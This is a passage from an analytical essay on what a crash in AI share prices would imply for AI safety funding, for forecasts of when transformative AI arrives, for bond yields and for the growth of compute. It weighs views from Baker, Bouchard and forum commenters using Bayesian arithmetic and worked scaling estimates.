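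Another reader noted that Google has plenty of its own money and that OpenAI and Anthropic have rich backers who could bail them out. Ellen expected the failure of one leading developer to spread to the others, because their investors are all relying on similar stories about future profits. That could well ruin small companies, but it is less likely to stop Google from lobbying, because Google can pay its lobbyists from its advertising business.

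Governments could also save the companies. Karthik Tadepalli argued in a comment on Ellen's Effective Altruism Forum post that competition with China would push any US government to support its AI industry. Ellen disagreed, but said he might change his mind if the US military greatly increased its contracts or the government offered help on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidised chipmaking and research. Ellen had already listed military support among the reasons a crash might not happen, and guessed that the Pentagon saw OpenAI and Anthropic as strategic assets.

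Ellen would welcome a crash even if a wider recession caused it. But he acknowledged that a recession would make it harder to fund organisers and harder for working people to mobilise. He would prefer a crash confined to AI, but that may not be possible.

### Others who want the bubble to burst

In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) estimates how much damage a crash could do to the rest of the economy. He puts AI investment at nearly $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3 percent of US output. If a fall in share prices across the market destroyed $30–40 trillion of wealth, and people cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would also fall by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. This assumes that the whole market loses up to half its value, far more than it lost this autumn.

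Baker still wants the crash to come soon. He argues that a bubble sends money to the wrong places and that the eventual losses grow the longer it lasts. In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), he called the November selloff "a good beginning". He thinks that once AI companies stop absorbing so much labour and material, the government could spend heavily on health care, education, childcare and clean energy without causing much inflation. In *Bursting The AI Bubble Just Might Be Better For (Almost) Everyone*, he admits that Congress might not spend enough, as happened after the technology and housing bubbles, and that unemployment could then stay high for years.

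Baker and Ellen both oppose rescuing AI companies, as does the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing members of the US Congress. But Baker and Ellen want different things afterwards. Baker would let insolvent companies go through bankruptcy, which wipes out shareholders and keeps useful businesses running. A bankrupt AI developer could then continue to sell and improve its models under new owners and with less debt, which could defeat Ellen's aim of restricting AI companies.

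They also disagree about the technology. Baker thinks "almost no one has any use for these frontier models" because cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download, can do most of what people need. OpenAI's $50 billion of annualised revenue suggests he underestimates demand for its products, though that figure doesn't show how much comes from its most advanced models. If he is right, downloadable models would be a problem for anyone who wants premarket approval, because a regulator can't recall copies people already have. Baker also reports that Chinese AI was taking a growing share of the world market even though an index of Chinese AI shares had fallen 40 percent by early November.

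Existing law offers some common ground. In *The AI Bubble* (2026), Baker pointed to a lawsuit in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of developing a dangerous product without sufficient safeguards. Bonta cites the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government website. Baker is not sure of the law, but thinks a court could restrict OpenAI before a major accident. This is close to the enforcement Ellen wanted, but Bonta's case is based on security incidents and does not depend on OpenAI being short of money.

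## The third view: a crash should make the community rethink whether transformative AI is near

Todd, Leicht and Ellen disagree about how the AI safety community should survive a crash or use one. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, thinks a crash should make people ask whether they were wrong about AI. She wrote the post for the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. She had been part of the movement since its early days. She asked readers to set the post aside until the bubble burst.

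Bouchard disputes the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive within about ten years. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and such AI would almost certainly be transformative. She thinks someone may well build AGI eventually, but nowhere near that soon.

### Two bets on one opinion

In her account, investors and AI safety researchers have relied on the same opinion, that AI models are already very capable and are improving fast. If investors lose their money because that opinion was wrong, people who based their timelines on it should doubt those timelines too.

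She thought there was already plenty of reason for doubt. In her view, businesses were getting little practical value from AI, and the tests on which models did well were too contrived to show what they could do at work. She also thought scaling, or improving models by training them with more computing power and data, was running out. She cited the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. He estimated that a developer would need a million times as much training compute to get another improvement from it as large as the one between successive GPT models. In a 2025 survey, 76 percent of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

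Bouchard wants a deeper review than the one that followed the collapse of FTX. She doesn't expect a crash to dry up grants as that collapse did, but she admires how eagerly people looked for lessons from it. Almost none of them had dealt with FTX personally, and outsiders knew little about what the movement's leaders had known. By contrast, most members have helped spread the belief that AGI is near, if only by assuming that the community was probably right.

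### Two ways to learn nothing

Bouchard feared that people would avoid such a review in one of two ways. The first is to reinterpret a failed forecast until it seems correct, a habit she attributes to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. After a crash, someone could claim that AI had been on course all along and that safety measures had held it back. Her real example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months. When the six months were up, he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, and later that it was true of many teams at Anthropic. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers, so Amodei had the direction right, but he missed his six-month deadline.

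The second is to keep moving the date. Elon Musk has said every year since about 2018 that Tesla's cars were roughly a year from driving themselves. Bouchard saw something similar in AI forecasting. During 2025, the estimate for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033, and she joked that the scenario *AI 2027* had become "AI 2029". Its forecasters have objected to comparisons like this. They say they were never confident about 2027, and that journalists mistakenly compared the most likely year in their old forecast with the median year in a newer one.

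Another sceptic, titotal, expected much the same behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, titotal predicted in *titotal's quick takes* that people would widely agree within a decade that AI progress had stalled. Those who feared AI and those who wanted to speed it up would both look silly and insist that success was only one better algorithm away.

### What an honest revision would look like

Bouchard admits that moving a date isn't wrong in itself, and that she can't say exactly when it becomes an evasion. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year, however many years have already passed without it. The date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is then always between six and seven years away, so it moves back by a year every year, and the forecaster has done nothing wrong. The Metaculus date moved three years in one year. On this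 simple model, the passage of time alone can't explain that, so the forecasters must have changed their minds about something. If they were revising the date honestly, they would state what it was and which other conclusions depended on it.

The same arithmetic shows why such forecasts are hard to test. Even if the forecaster is right, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten years will pass without AGI. Someone who gave AGI a 60 percent chance by 2033 can say in 2034 that 60 percent was still the right number. Bouchard compares this with the election forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight, which published its methods and polls so outsiders could find out what had gone wrong. The remedy is for forecasters to predict smaller developments along the way, such as AI revenue or the length of the tasks that models can finish, and to write down in advance which results would change their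 minds.

Some people do this. In December 2024 a forecaster at the newsletter Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025 in a public survey, and she later published her score. She had been somewhat too optimistic about test results and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen lowered his odds of a crash because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. In both cases a reader can see the old number, the new one and the reason for the change.

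### Is a 10 percent chance enough?

The most popular reply to Bouchard came from a commenter, Mjreard, who agreed that the movement overestimates how near AGI is and will lose some credibility for it. But he thought a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within the decade was enough to justify the movement's resources, which he put at a few hundred million dollars a year and a few hundred people. A survey in which most researchers call something "unlikely" is consistent with a 10 percent chance, though others pointed out that it doesn't show most of them think the chance is that high. Another commenter added that an election forecaster isn't discredited when a candidate they gave a 40 percent chance wins.

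Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, took this reasoning further. He argued that people should treat the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving as the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. In January 2026, he put that deadline at 2026. If the year ends without AGI, that won't refute his estimate, which gave this outcome a 90 percent chance, but he will have no treaty and no obvious new deadline.

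Bouchard answered that she did not object to preparing for unlikely disasters. She put the chance of AGI within a decade at well under 0.05 percent, while much of the movement put it at 50 percent or more, and she thought an error that large must come from bad habits of reasoning. Those habits could also lead people to study the wrong kind of AI. She preferred to wait until researchers understand how AGI will work. She argued that they might then learn more about making it safe with a $1 million grant than they could with Moskovitz's whole fortune today.

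Bouchard's estimate is the weakest part of this answer. She also says that nobody can reliably forecast when scientific breakthroughs will happen, and that guesses about AGI, including her own, are worth very little. As one commenter told her, someone who believes that shouldn't be so sure that AGI is far off. Unpredictability would justify a wide range of dates, which would probably put the chance of AGI in the next ten years well above 0.05 percent.

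A commenter called Arepo made a better objection to Mjreard, that money spent on AI safety could have gone to something else, such as nuclear disarmament or better relations between countries. Mjreard replied that comparing the expected benefits of each already takes this into account. It does, but the comparison then depends on the other risks too. Arepo thought it reasonable to put the chance of some other catastrophe capable of wrecking civilisation at 1 to 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, the chance over a decade is nearly 10 percent, about the same as Mjreard's figure for transformative AI, which, unlike the catastrophes, might turn out well.

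So a 10 percent chance is enough to take AI seriously, but how to divide the money also depends on what the next dollar would achieve in each field. The trade-off is real, and another commenter named several organisations working on global catastrophes that had shrunk or turned almost entirely to AI. Some AI safety work might even do harm. Arepo's examples were proposals to race China to advanced AI or to sabotage other countries' projects.

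### Did investors ever expect AGI?

The other main reply is that investors were never betting on AGI, so their losses can't show that it is far off. David Mathers, another commenter, pointed out that AI could justify high share prices merely by making office workers much more productive. Bouchard agreed about the investors, because she had read every analyst report she could find and none treated AGI as a serious possibility.

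But she thought this made a crash more informative. Although a computer that plays chess well may still be nowhere near AGI, one that can't play chess surely isn't close. Similarly, if AI can't produce even the modest gains that investors hope for, it is unlikely to replace most human work soon.

Bouchard's argument is good if the bust is capability-led, meaning that AI doesn't work well enough to be worth paying for. It is much weaker if AI works but the companies selling it lose money anyway, because competition has pushed down their prices or because they borrowed too much. A credit-led bust would therefore hardly bear on her conclusion. Her answer to Mathers also weakens her opening claim. If investors only ever expected better office software, they don't share the movement's belief in AGI, only its belief that models are useful and improving. The evidence about that second belief has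 changed a great deal since she wrote.

### Which of her premises have lasted

The claim that AI has little practical value has held up worst. By late 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly four times its 2025 revenue. Bouchard also thought that test results made AI look more useful than it was, but the Planned Obsolescence forecaster's errors about 2025 suggest the opposite.

The same forecaster published predictions about software for 2026 on 14 January. Within a couple of months they seemed "much too conservative" to her, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence. By then she had joined METR, a research organisation that rates programming tasks by how long they would take a human expert.

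Mathematics has moved even faster. In the December 2025 thread, Bouchard said she knew of no notable new idea from a language model in any academic field. A commenter trying to persuade her to take AI more seriously gave a 60 percent chance that AI would produce proofs good enough for a middling journal within six or seven years, then decided this was a little too soon. Ten months later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

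Bouchard's claim about scaling was partly right, but a limit on one kind of scaling didn't stop progress. Ord's estimate concerned one way of using more computing power, and developers found others. According to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, progress has probably sped up because models now do much more computing when they answer a question, mostly by reasoning at length before they reply. Whether this can continue is a separate question.

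In the 2025 thread, Bouchard listed the evidence that would change her mind and scored each item out of five for importance. She gave the top score of five to AI that came up with correct new ideas on its own, in fields such as science, medicine or philosophy. In 2026 she accepted that language models had become important in coding and some mathematical research, but said these fields suited them unusually well. She still called the technology a dead end and said it wasn't improving much.

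This looks rather like the first evasion she warned about. But she had said in the original thread that success in mathematics might matter only for mathematics, so she didn't invent the exception afterwards. The exception is also reasonable, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, and few jobs have such a clear test of success. Still, one of her two most important tests has been at least partly met, and that ought to change an estimate as low as 0.05 percent.

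Several of Bouchard's points hold up. In 2025 she pointed out that sales show customers want AI, not that they make money from it. She is also right that high test scores may not carry over to ordinary work, and that people can mistake a graph built on guesses for a measurement. As a remedy, according to her list of posts, she proposed in May 2026 that organisations in the movement pay outside experts to review their drafts and research proposals. Such reviews would be useful whether or not AGI is near.

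Bouchard's idea of recording forecasts in advance has lasted best, and her critics in the thread supported it too. She has offered to bet a small sum for charity that AI is in a bubble that will burst within about seven years, and at last report she was still looking for someone to accept. Anthropic has made a more important forecast that can be checked much sooner: it predicts what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable claim and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said a more precise one with intermediate milestones would have been better.

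## What a fall in AI share prices says about AI progress

Bouchard thinks a crash should make people doubt that transformative AI is near, while some of her critics think it would provide almost no evidence either way. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show where they disagree. It compares how likely a crash would be if transformative AI were near with how likely it would be otherwise. The further apart these two probabilities are, the more people should revise their view after a crash, and if the two are equal, they should not revise it at all.

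### A worked example

Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 40 percent chance of arriving within five years. They think AI shares have a 25 percent chance of crashing in the coming year if it is that close, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Now imagine 1,000 possible futures. Transformative AI arrives within five years in 400 of them, and shares crash in 100 of those. Shares crash in 240 of the other 600. Transformative AI therefore arrives within five years in 100 of the 340 futures with a crash, so after a crash this person should lower their estimate from 40 percent to about 29 percent.

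The figures are only illustrative, but they make it easy to see how much depends on the cause of the crash.

| What happens | Chance if transformative AI is near | Chance otherwise | New estimate, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash of unknown cause | 25% | 40% | about 29% |
| A credit-led bust | 30% | 33% | about 38% |
| A capability-led bust | 5% | 25% | about 12% |

Each row is a separate example, and only the ratio between the two chances in a row affects its result. In the table, a credit-led bust is more likely than a crash of any kind, which is impossible, but chances of 3 percent and 3.3 percent would also give 38 percent. The ratio for a credit-led bust is close to one because lenders can panic over a default or a rise in interest rates however good the models are. Models are much less likely to stall if transformative AI is less than five years away, so a capability-led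 bust would be strong evidence that it is further away.

A 60 percent fall that began with failed bond sales should therefore change this person's mind less than a 30 percent fall that followed a run of disappointing models. The cause will often be unclear. If they thought a crash was 80 percent likely to be credit-led and 20 percent likely to be capability-led, they could average the two results using those weights and arrive at about 33 percent.

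The same arithmetic applies to booms. In the first example, shares don't crash in 660 of the 1,000 futures, and 300 of those 660 contain transformative AI. A year without a crash should therefore raise the estimate from 40 percent to about 45 percent. Three such years in a row would raise it to about 57 percent, if each year counted as fresh evidence and the deadline stayed five years away. A crash in the fourth year would lower it to about 45 percent, still above the original 40 percent.

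Anyone who lengthens their timelines after a crash should have shortened them while prices were rising. A sceptic who dismissed Nvidia's long rise as hype can't then treat its fall as proof that AI has failed. The same applies to an enthusiast who cited the rise as evidence of progress and then dismisses the fall as noise.

### How often AI shares crash anyway

Both probabilities in the first example are fairly high because AI shares often crash. Nvidia's, for example, fell by more than half in both 2018 and 2022. Within two years of the first fall, OpenAI had released GPT-2 and GPT-3, which showed how much language models improve with size. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, when Nvidia's shares were still far below their peak, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Anyone who had lengthened their timelines because of either fall would soon have seen that this was a mistake.

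These are only two cases, and neither fall had much to do with AI research. Cryptocurrency miners stopped buying Nvidia's chips in 2018, and interest rates rose quickly in 2022. Nvidia also depends much more on AI now. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that data centres brought in $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion in revenue in one quarter of early 2026. A fall in its shares today is probably better evidence about AI than the earlier falls were, but it is still weak evidence about whether models are improving.

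Wang and Chen describe a price as the value of the profits that investors can reasonably expect plus a bubble, which investors pay for because they expect to resell at a higher price. The bubble can disappear without anyone learning anything new about AI. Wang and Chen also cite research in which the shares of innovative companies rise and fall like a bubble during a real technological revolution, while investors are still learning what the technology is worth. Other research they cite found that industries whose shares have risen very sharply are more likely to crash, although their average returns afterwards aren't necessarily lower. These findings suggest that a crash is quite likely whether or not transformative AI is near.

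Option prices give another estimate of how common crashes are. Todd based his 15 percent chance of Nvidia halving within a year on its implied volatility, which was about 60 percent in May 2024. Implied volatility is the size of yearly price swings that would justify the price of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. A simple bell-curve calculation gives a chance of 12 to 17 percent, depending on the average growth assumed for the share.

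In the comments, a reader using another method got about 5 percent. The reader looked at an option to sell Nvidia shares roughly a year later for $450, about half their price at the time. The option's price would change by about 5 cents if the share price moved by a dollar. Traders often use this ratio, called delta, as a rough estimate of the chance that an option will pay off. The option cost $13, and a commenter calculated that if it paid off only 5 percent of the time, it would have to pay $260 on average when it did. Nvidia would then have lost nearly four-fifths of its value, so the commenter suggested that buyers were insuring themselves against something very strange.

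But delta can be far from the chance of a payoff when a share is volatile and the option runs for a whole year. In the standard option formula, a volatility of about 55 percent gives both the $13 price and the 5-cent delta, and it implies about a 14 percent chance of a payoff. So the evidence the reader found supports Todd's estimate. That estimate and the 14 percent may both be somewhat high, because investors pay extra for protection against a crash.

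If the chance really were 15 percent a year and the years were independent, Nvidia would more likely than not have at least one such year in any five.

### Prices and direct measurements

Investors learn about AI largely from the same model releases, test results and sales figures as everyone else, so someone who has already studied these will learn little more from share prices. If independent tests show that models improved as fast as usual during the year shares crashed, a slowdown in capabilities is very unlikely to have caused the crash. The remaining explanations, such as tight credit or a burst bubble, are about as likely whether or not transformative AI is near.

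Between January and June 2022, Nvidia's shares did badly, but the estimated chance on Metaculus of human-level AI before 2040 rose steeply. It rose again after ChatGPT came out, and by autumn 2023 it was consistently above 95 percent. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports these forecasts and also examines share prices around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 showed a clear response, even when forecasters took the release as a sign of faster progress. Nvidia's price is so volatile that a modest response could have gone undetected. But if good news about AI has no visible effect on Nvidia's price, a fall in that price is weak evidence of bad news about AI.

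Share prices can still reflect information that the public lacks. Some investors know how many chips customers have ordered, and some may hear about a model before its release. METR, for instance, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But such information comes only days or weeks early, and AI timelines span years. Share prices may be more useful for judging how much customers will pay for AI, which tests of ability don't measure. This demand matters because transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy, but companies' revenue is usually a better guide to demand than their share prices.

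### What interest rates might reveal

Some economists think bonds are a better guide than shares to what investors expect from AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) would rise if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. In both cases savings become scarcer, so borrowers have to pay higher interest rates.

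In the simplest version, r = ρ + g/σ. Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31 percent. In an earlier version of their paper, posted online in January 2023, they concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

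Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. A share is worth roughly its yearly dividend divided by the difference between the interest rate and the dividend's growth rate. Suppose σ is one-half and dividends grow as fast as the economy. If investors raise their growth forecast from 1 to 3 percent, the interest rate goes from 3 to 7 percent. The difference doubles from 2 to 4 percentage points, so the share loses half its value. AI shares could therefore fall because investors became more optimistic about economic growth, although AI companies' profits would probably grow faster than the economy.

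Chow and colleagues give other reasons to distrust share prices. Shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, governments might seize the profits if it didn't, and the company that succeeded might not be publicly listed. The last reason is weaker now that investors can buy shares in Anthropic.

In forecasts and bond yields from dozens of countries, real interest rates rose by about half a percentage point on average when expected growth rose by one point. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates, so real rates also depend heavily on other factors.

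Andrews and Farboodi tested the theory more directly with their 30 release dates and found that yields moved the other way. Long-term US government bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether this could be chance, they measured the changes around random dates within each year, repeating the draw 5,000 times. After correcting for the number of bonds examined, they found that a fall as large as the one within 15 trading days of a release would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. The result for 30 trading days was not statistically significant.

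The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasters bringing forward their date for general AI. Taken literally, the simple theory implies that each release made investors expect either slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or unlimited abundance. Over all 30 releases, the implied drop in expected growth comes to about 1.5 percentage points a year. Andrews and Farboodi consider these changes surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

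One explanation is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, so investors would accept lower yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that raising annual productivity growth by a tenth of a percentage point would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, because tax revenue would grow much faster than spending. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against this explanation.

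The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about interest rates from two models of transformative AI. In the first, people's share of the income from automated labour depends on their wealth when transformative AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that expecting this could raise one-year interest rates to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent otherwise. In the second, AI can shift wealth towards owners of risky assets, while holders of safe bonds may fall behind. The safe interest rate then falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If the effect on interest rates depends on who benefits from AI, interest rates alone can't show how soon investors expect it.

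The bond evidence is also less settled than it first appeared. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases but rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the effect across all the models was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it further away. That part of Andrews and Farboodi's result may therefore depend on which models they included.

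### The high yields of autumn 2026

Long-term interest rates were unusually high when AI shares fell. On 15 October the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.10 percent (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Most of the rise since February had been in real rates (Chinn, 2026, *Is It Real?*), so higher expected inflation can't account for much of it. By one measure, yields rose mainly because investors expected stronger economic growth (Phillips, 2026, *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*). A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that investors were expecting an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

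This sounds like the theory of Chow and colleagues, but the yields were much too low to suggest that investors gave transformative AI a 40 percent chance of arriving within five years. If growth stays at 1 percent for five years and then has a 40 percent chance of jumping to 30 percent, the real yield on a ten-year bond should be about 5.7 percent, using the same values of ρ and σ as before. With a 10 percent chance of the jump, it should be about 2.8 percent. If investors expected inflation of 2 to 3 percent, a nominal yield of 5.1 percent would leave a real yield of about 2 to 3 percent. That is compatible with a 10 percent chance of transformative AI, but also with no chance, since the formula gives 2 percent without AI and other things affect interest rates too.

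One of those is borrowing. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that real borrowing costs in the major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade in August, as governments and AI companies sold more bonds. Borrowing to build data centres can therefore raise interest rates even if no investor expects AI to transform the economy.

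In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) used the fall in AI shares in the first week of November to test whether AI or government deficits had pushed up long-term yields. Brooks argued that if AI were responsible, those yields should have dropped when the shares did. Yields on two-year and ten-year bonds dipped, but the rate that investors expected for the decade starting in 2036 did not, and Brooks concluded that deficits were to blame. However, the US midterm elections that week may also have changed how much investors expected the government to borrow, so this wasn't a clean test.

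Yields did fall on some days of bad news about AI. On 15 October the ten-year yield dropped by 0.09 percentage points during an AI scare, even though two reports had shown higher inflation than expected, which normally pushes yields up. The drop fits Chow and colleagues' theory better than Andrews and Farboodi's results, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that nervous investors moved their money into safe bonds.

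In the week ending 20 November, the worst of the selloff, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.29 percentage points, its largest weekly rise since April 2025, according to a social media post shared in 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Holds Above 5% for 27 Days* (2026). Under Chow and colleagues' theory, yields would have fallen if investors had been giving up on an AI-driven boom in economic growth. A rise in interest rates for some other reason would explain both the higher yields and some of the drop in share prices. Such a rise would be about as likely whether transformative AI was five years away or fifty.

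## How far less money would slow AI

A crash could also delay transformative AI directly, because companies with less money buy less computing power. This delay doesn't depend on what people learn from the crash, so even a credit-led bust could cause it.

### From share prices to slower progress

When AI shares fall, capital becomes more expensive within days. A company that raises money by selling shares has to give up a larger stake for each dollar, and lenders charge higher interest because they see a higher risk of default.

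Orders take longer to fall, because big companies revise their spending plans only a few times a year and much of what they have ordered is hard to cancel. Micron, for example, has already sold three-quarters of the memory chips it can make in 2027. Even if a company stopped ordering today, chips and buildings would probably keep arriving for another year or two. Developers then need time to train better models on the chips and then test them. Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs alone at three to four months, according to the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026).

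Together these steps suggest that lower spending would start to hold back the best models roughly two years after a crash. Todd reached a similar figure and added that further advances might have attracted new investment by then. This persuaded the reader who had argued that a burst bubble would slow AI a great deal, and who now thought it less likely that falling investment and disappointing models would keep making each other worse. But research could slow sooner at a developer that rents its chips on short contracts, because it can stop paying for experiments almost at once.

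### How much is already committed?

Leicht went further than Todd. He wrote in August 2025 that funding for the next few years of computing power was "mostly committed", and that arguably enough computing power to build AGI was already on the way. He expected the leading developers to lose some computing power and a few staff in a crash, because a lot of their researchers believe in the work and aren't there mainly for the money.

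The largest companies' finances mostly support his view. Bank of America expects the eight big spenders to be able to fund most of their capital spending through 2028 with their own cash. Hyperscalers have also already signed leases on many data centres that aren't yet in use.

But a lease doesn't give the builder any money until the data centre is ready, and a builder that can't borrow in the meantime may never finish it. Borrowing has already become very expensive for weaker companies such as CoreWeave. The cash forecasts also depend partly on AI sales, so they would be too high in a revenue-led bust. And even if a company has committed to buying chips, it may use more of them to serve paying customers and fewer for research when money is short.

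Leicht's claim therefore looks sound for 2027 and for the richest companies, but weaker for 2028 and for developers that rely on small cloud companies. Contracts can't establish whether the computing power on the way is enough for AGI, so that remains a guess.

Even if every order arrives, growth could slow sharply. Suppose a developer's computing power has been growing 4.5-fold a year, so nearly four-fifths of what it has today was added in the past year. If it adds the same amount next year, its total will grow only 1.8-fold. If it instead adds a third less each year, its total will grow 1.5-fold next year and 1.3-fold the year after. The developer would still have more computing power than ever, but AI progress has so far depended on the total multiplying every year.

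### Turning slower growth into years

We can estimate the delay using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability doubles effective compute, even if no one buys more chips.

If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold, effective compute grows 27-fold a year. A goal three years away at that rate needs about 20,000 times today's effective compute (27 × 27 × 27). If growth in computing power drops to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows only 9-fold a year and reaching the goal takes 4.5 years. If growth in algorithmic efficiency also drops, to 4-fold a year, it takes about 5.5 years. In general, the number of years is the logarithm of the total growth needed divided by the logarithm of yearly growth.

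The figure of 4.5 comes from estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). *A Rosetta Stone* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on a single scale of ability. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

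To separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing power, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family in the same way but at different sizes, so differences in ability reflected computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone would have raised the ability of the best models by about 0.3 units a year. By their figures, 4.5-fold growth in computing power accounts for almost exactly the remaining 0.25 units, so algorithms contributed slightly more than half of the improvement.

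But results differed considerably across the three families, and the estimates of yearly algorithmic gains ranged from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. Across that range, the slowdown in computing power would stretch three years to between 3.8 and 11 years.

Other estimates of yearly gains also differ. Whitfill and colleagues put them at about 3.5-fold. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, put them at 16- to 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That estimate measures how quickly developers learn to match existing abilities with less computing power, which may be easier than reaching new ones.

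| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source | What three years becomes if growth in computing power falls from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 5.0 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.5 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low estimate | 4.0 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate | 3.7 years |

The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when computing power is scarce. That assumption matters more than the choice between these estimates.

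### Do better algorithms need more chips?

AI developers have recently published figures that make algorithms look more important. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. Outsiders had generally assumed that they took more. The largest models may still have exceeded that figure, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

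If outsiders have overestimated training compute in general, it may have grown more slowly than they thought, in which case better algorithms must account for more of AI's progress. If training compute had only doubled each year, algorithms would have improved about 13-fold a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues used. Slowing compute growth from 2-fold to 1.5-fold a year would then make three years of progress take only about 3.3 years.

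OpenAI's data support the same conclusion, at least until the end of 2025. The company published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from huge amounts of text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored nearly the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason. Overall progress sped up during that period, with the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rising almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*).

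But reasoning models also need a lot of computing power. They learn through reinforcement learning, which developers had previously given little of their computing power. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of that power. If so, some of the apparent gain from algorithms came from moving chips to a better use, which a developer can do only once.

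A developer may need many chips even if its training run is small. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of the computing power used for research and development. Most of the rest goes to experiments, which researchers use to find better algorithms. Kaplan himself called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

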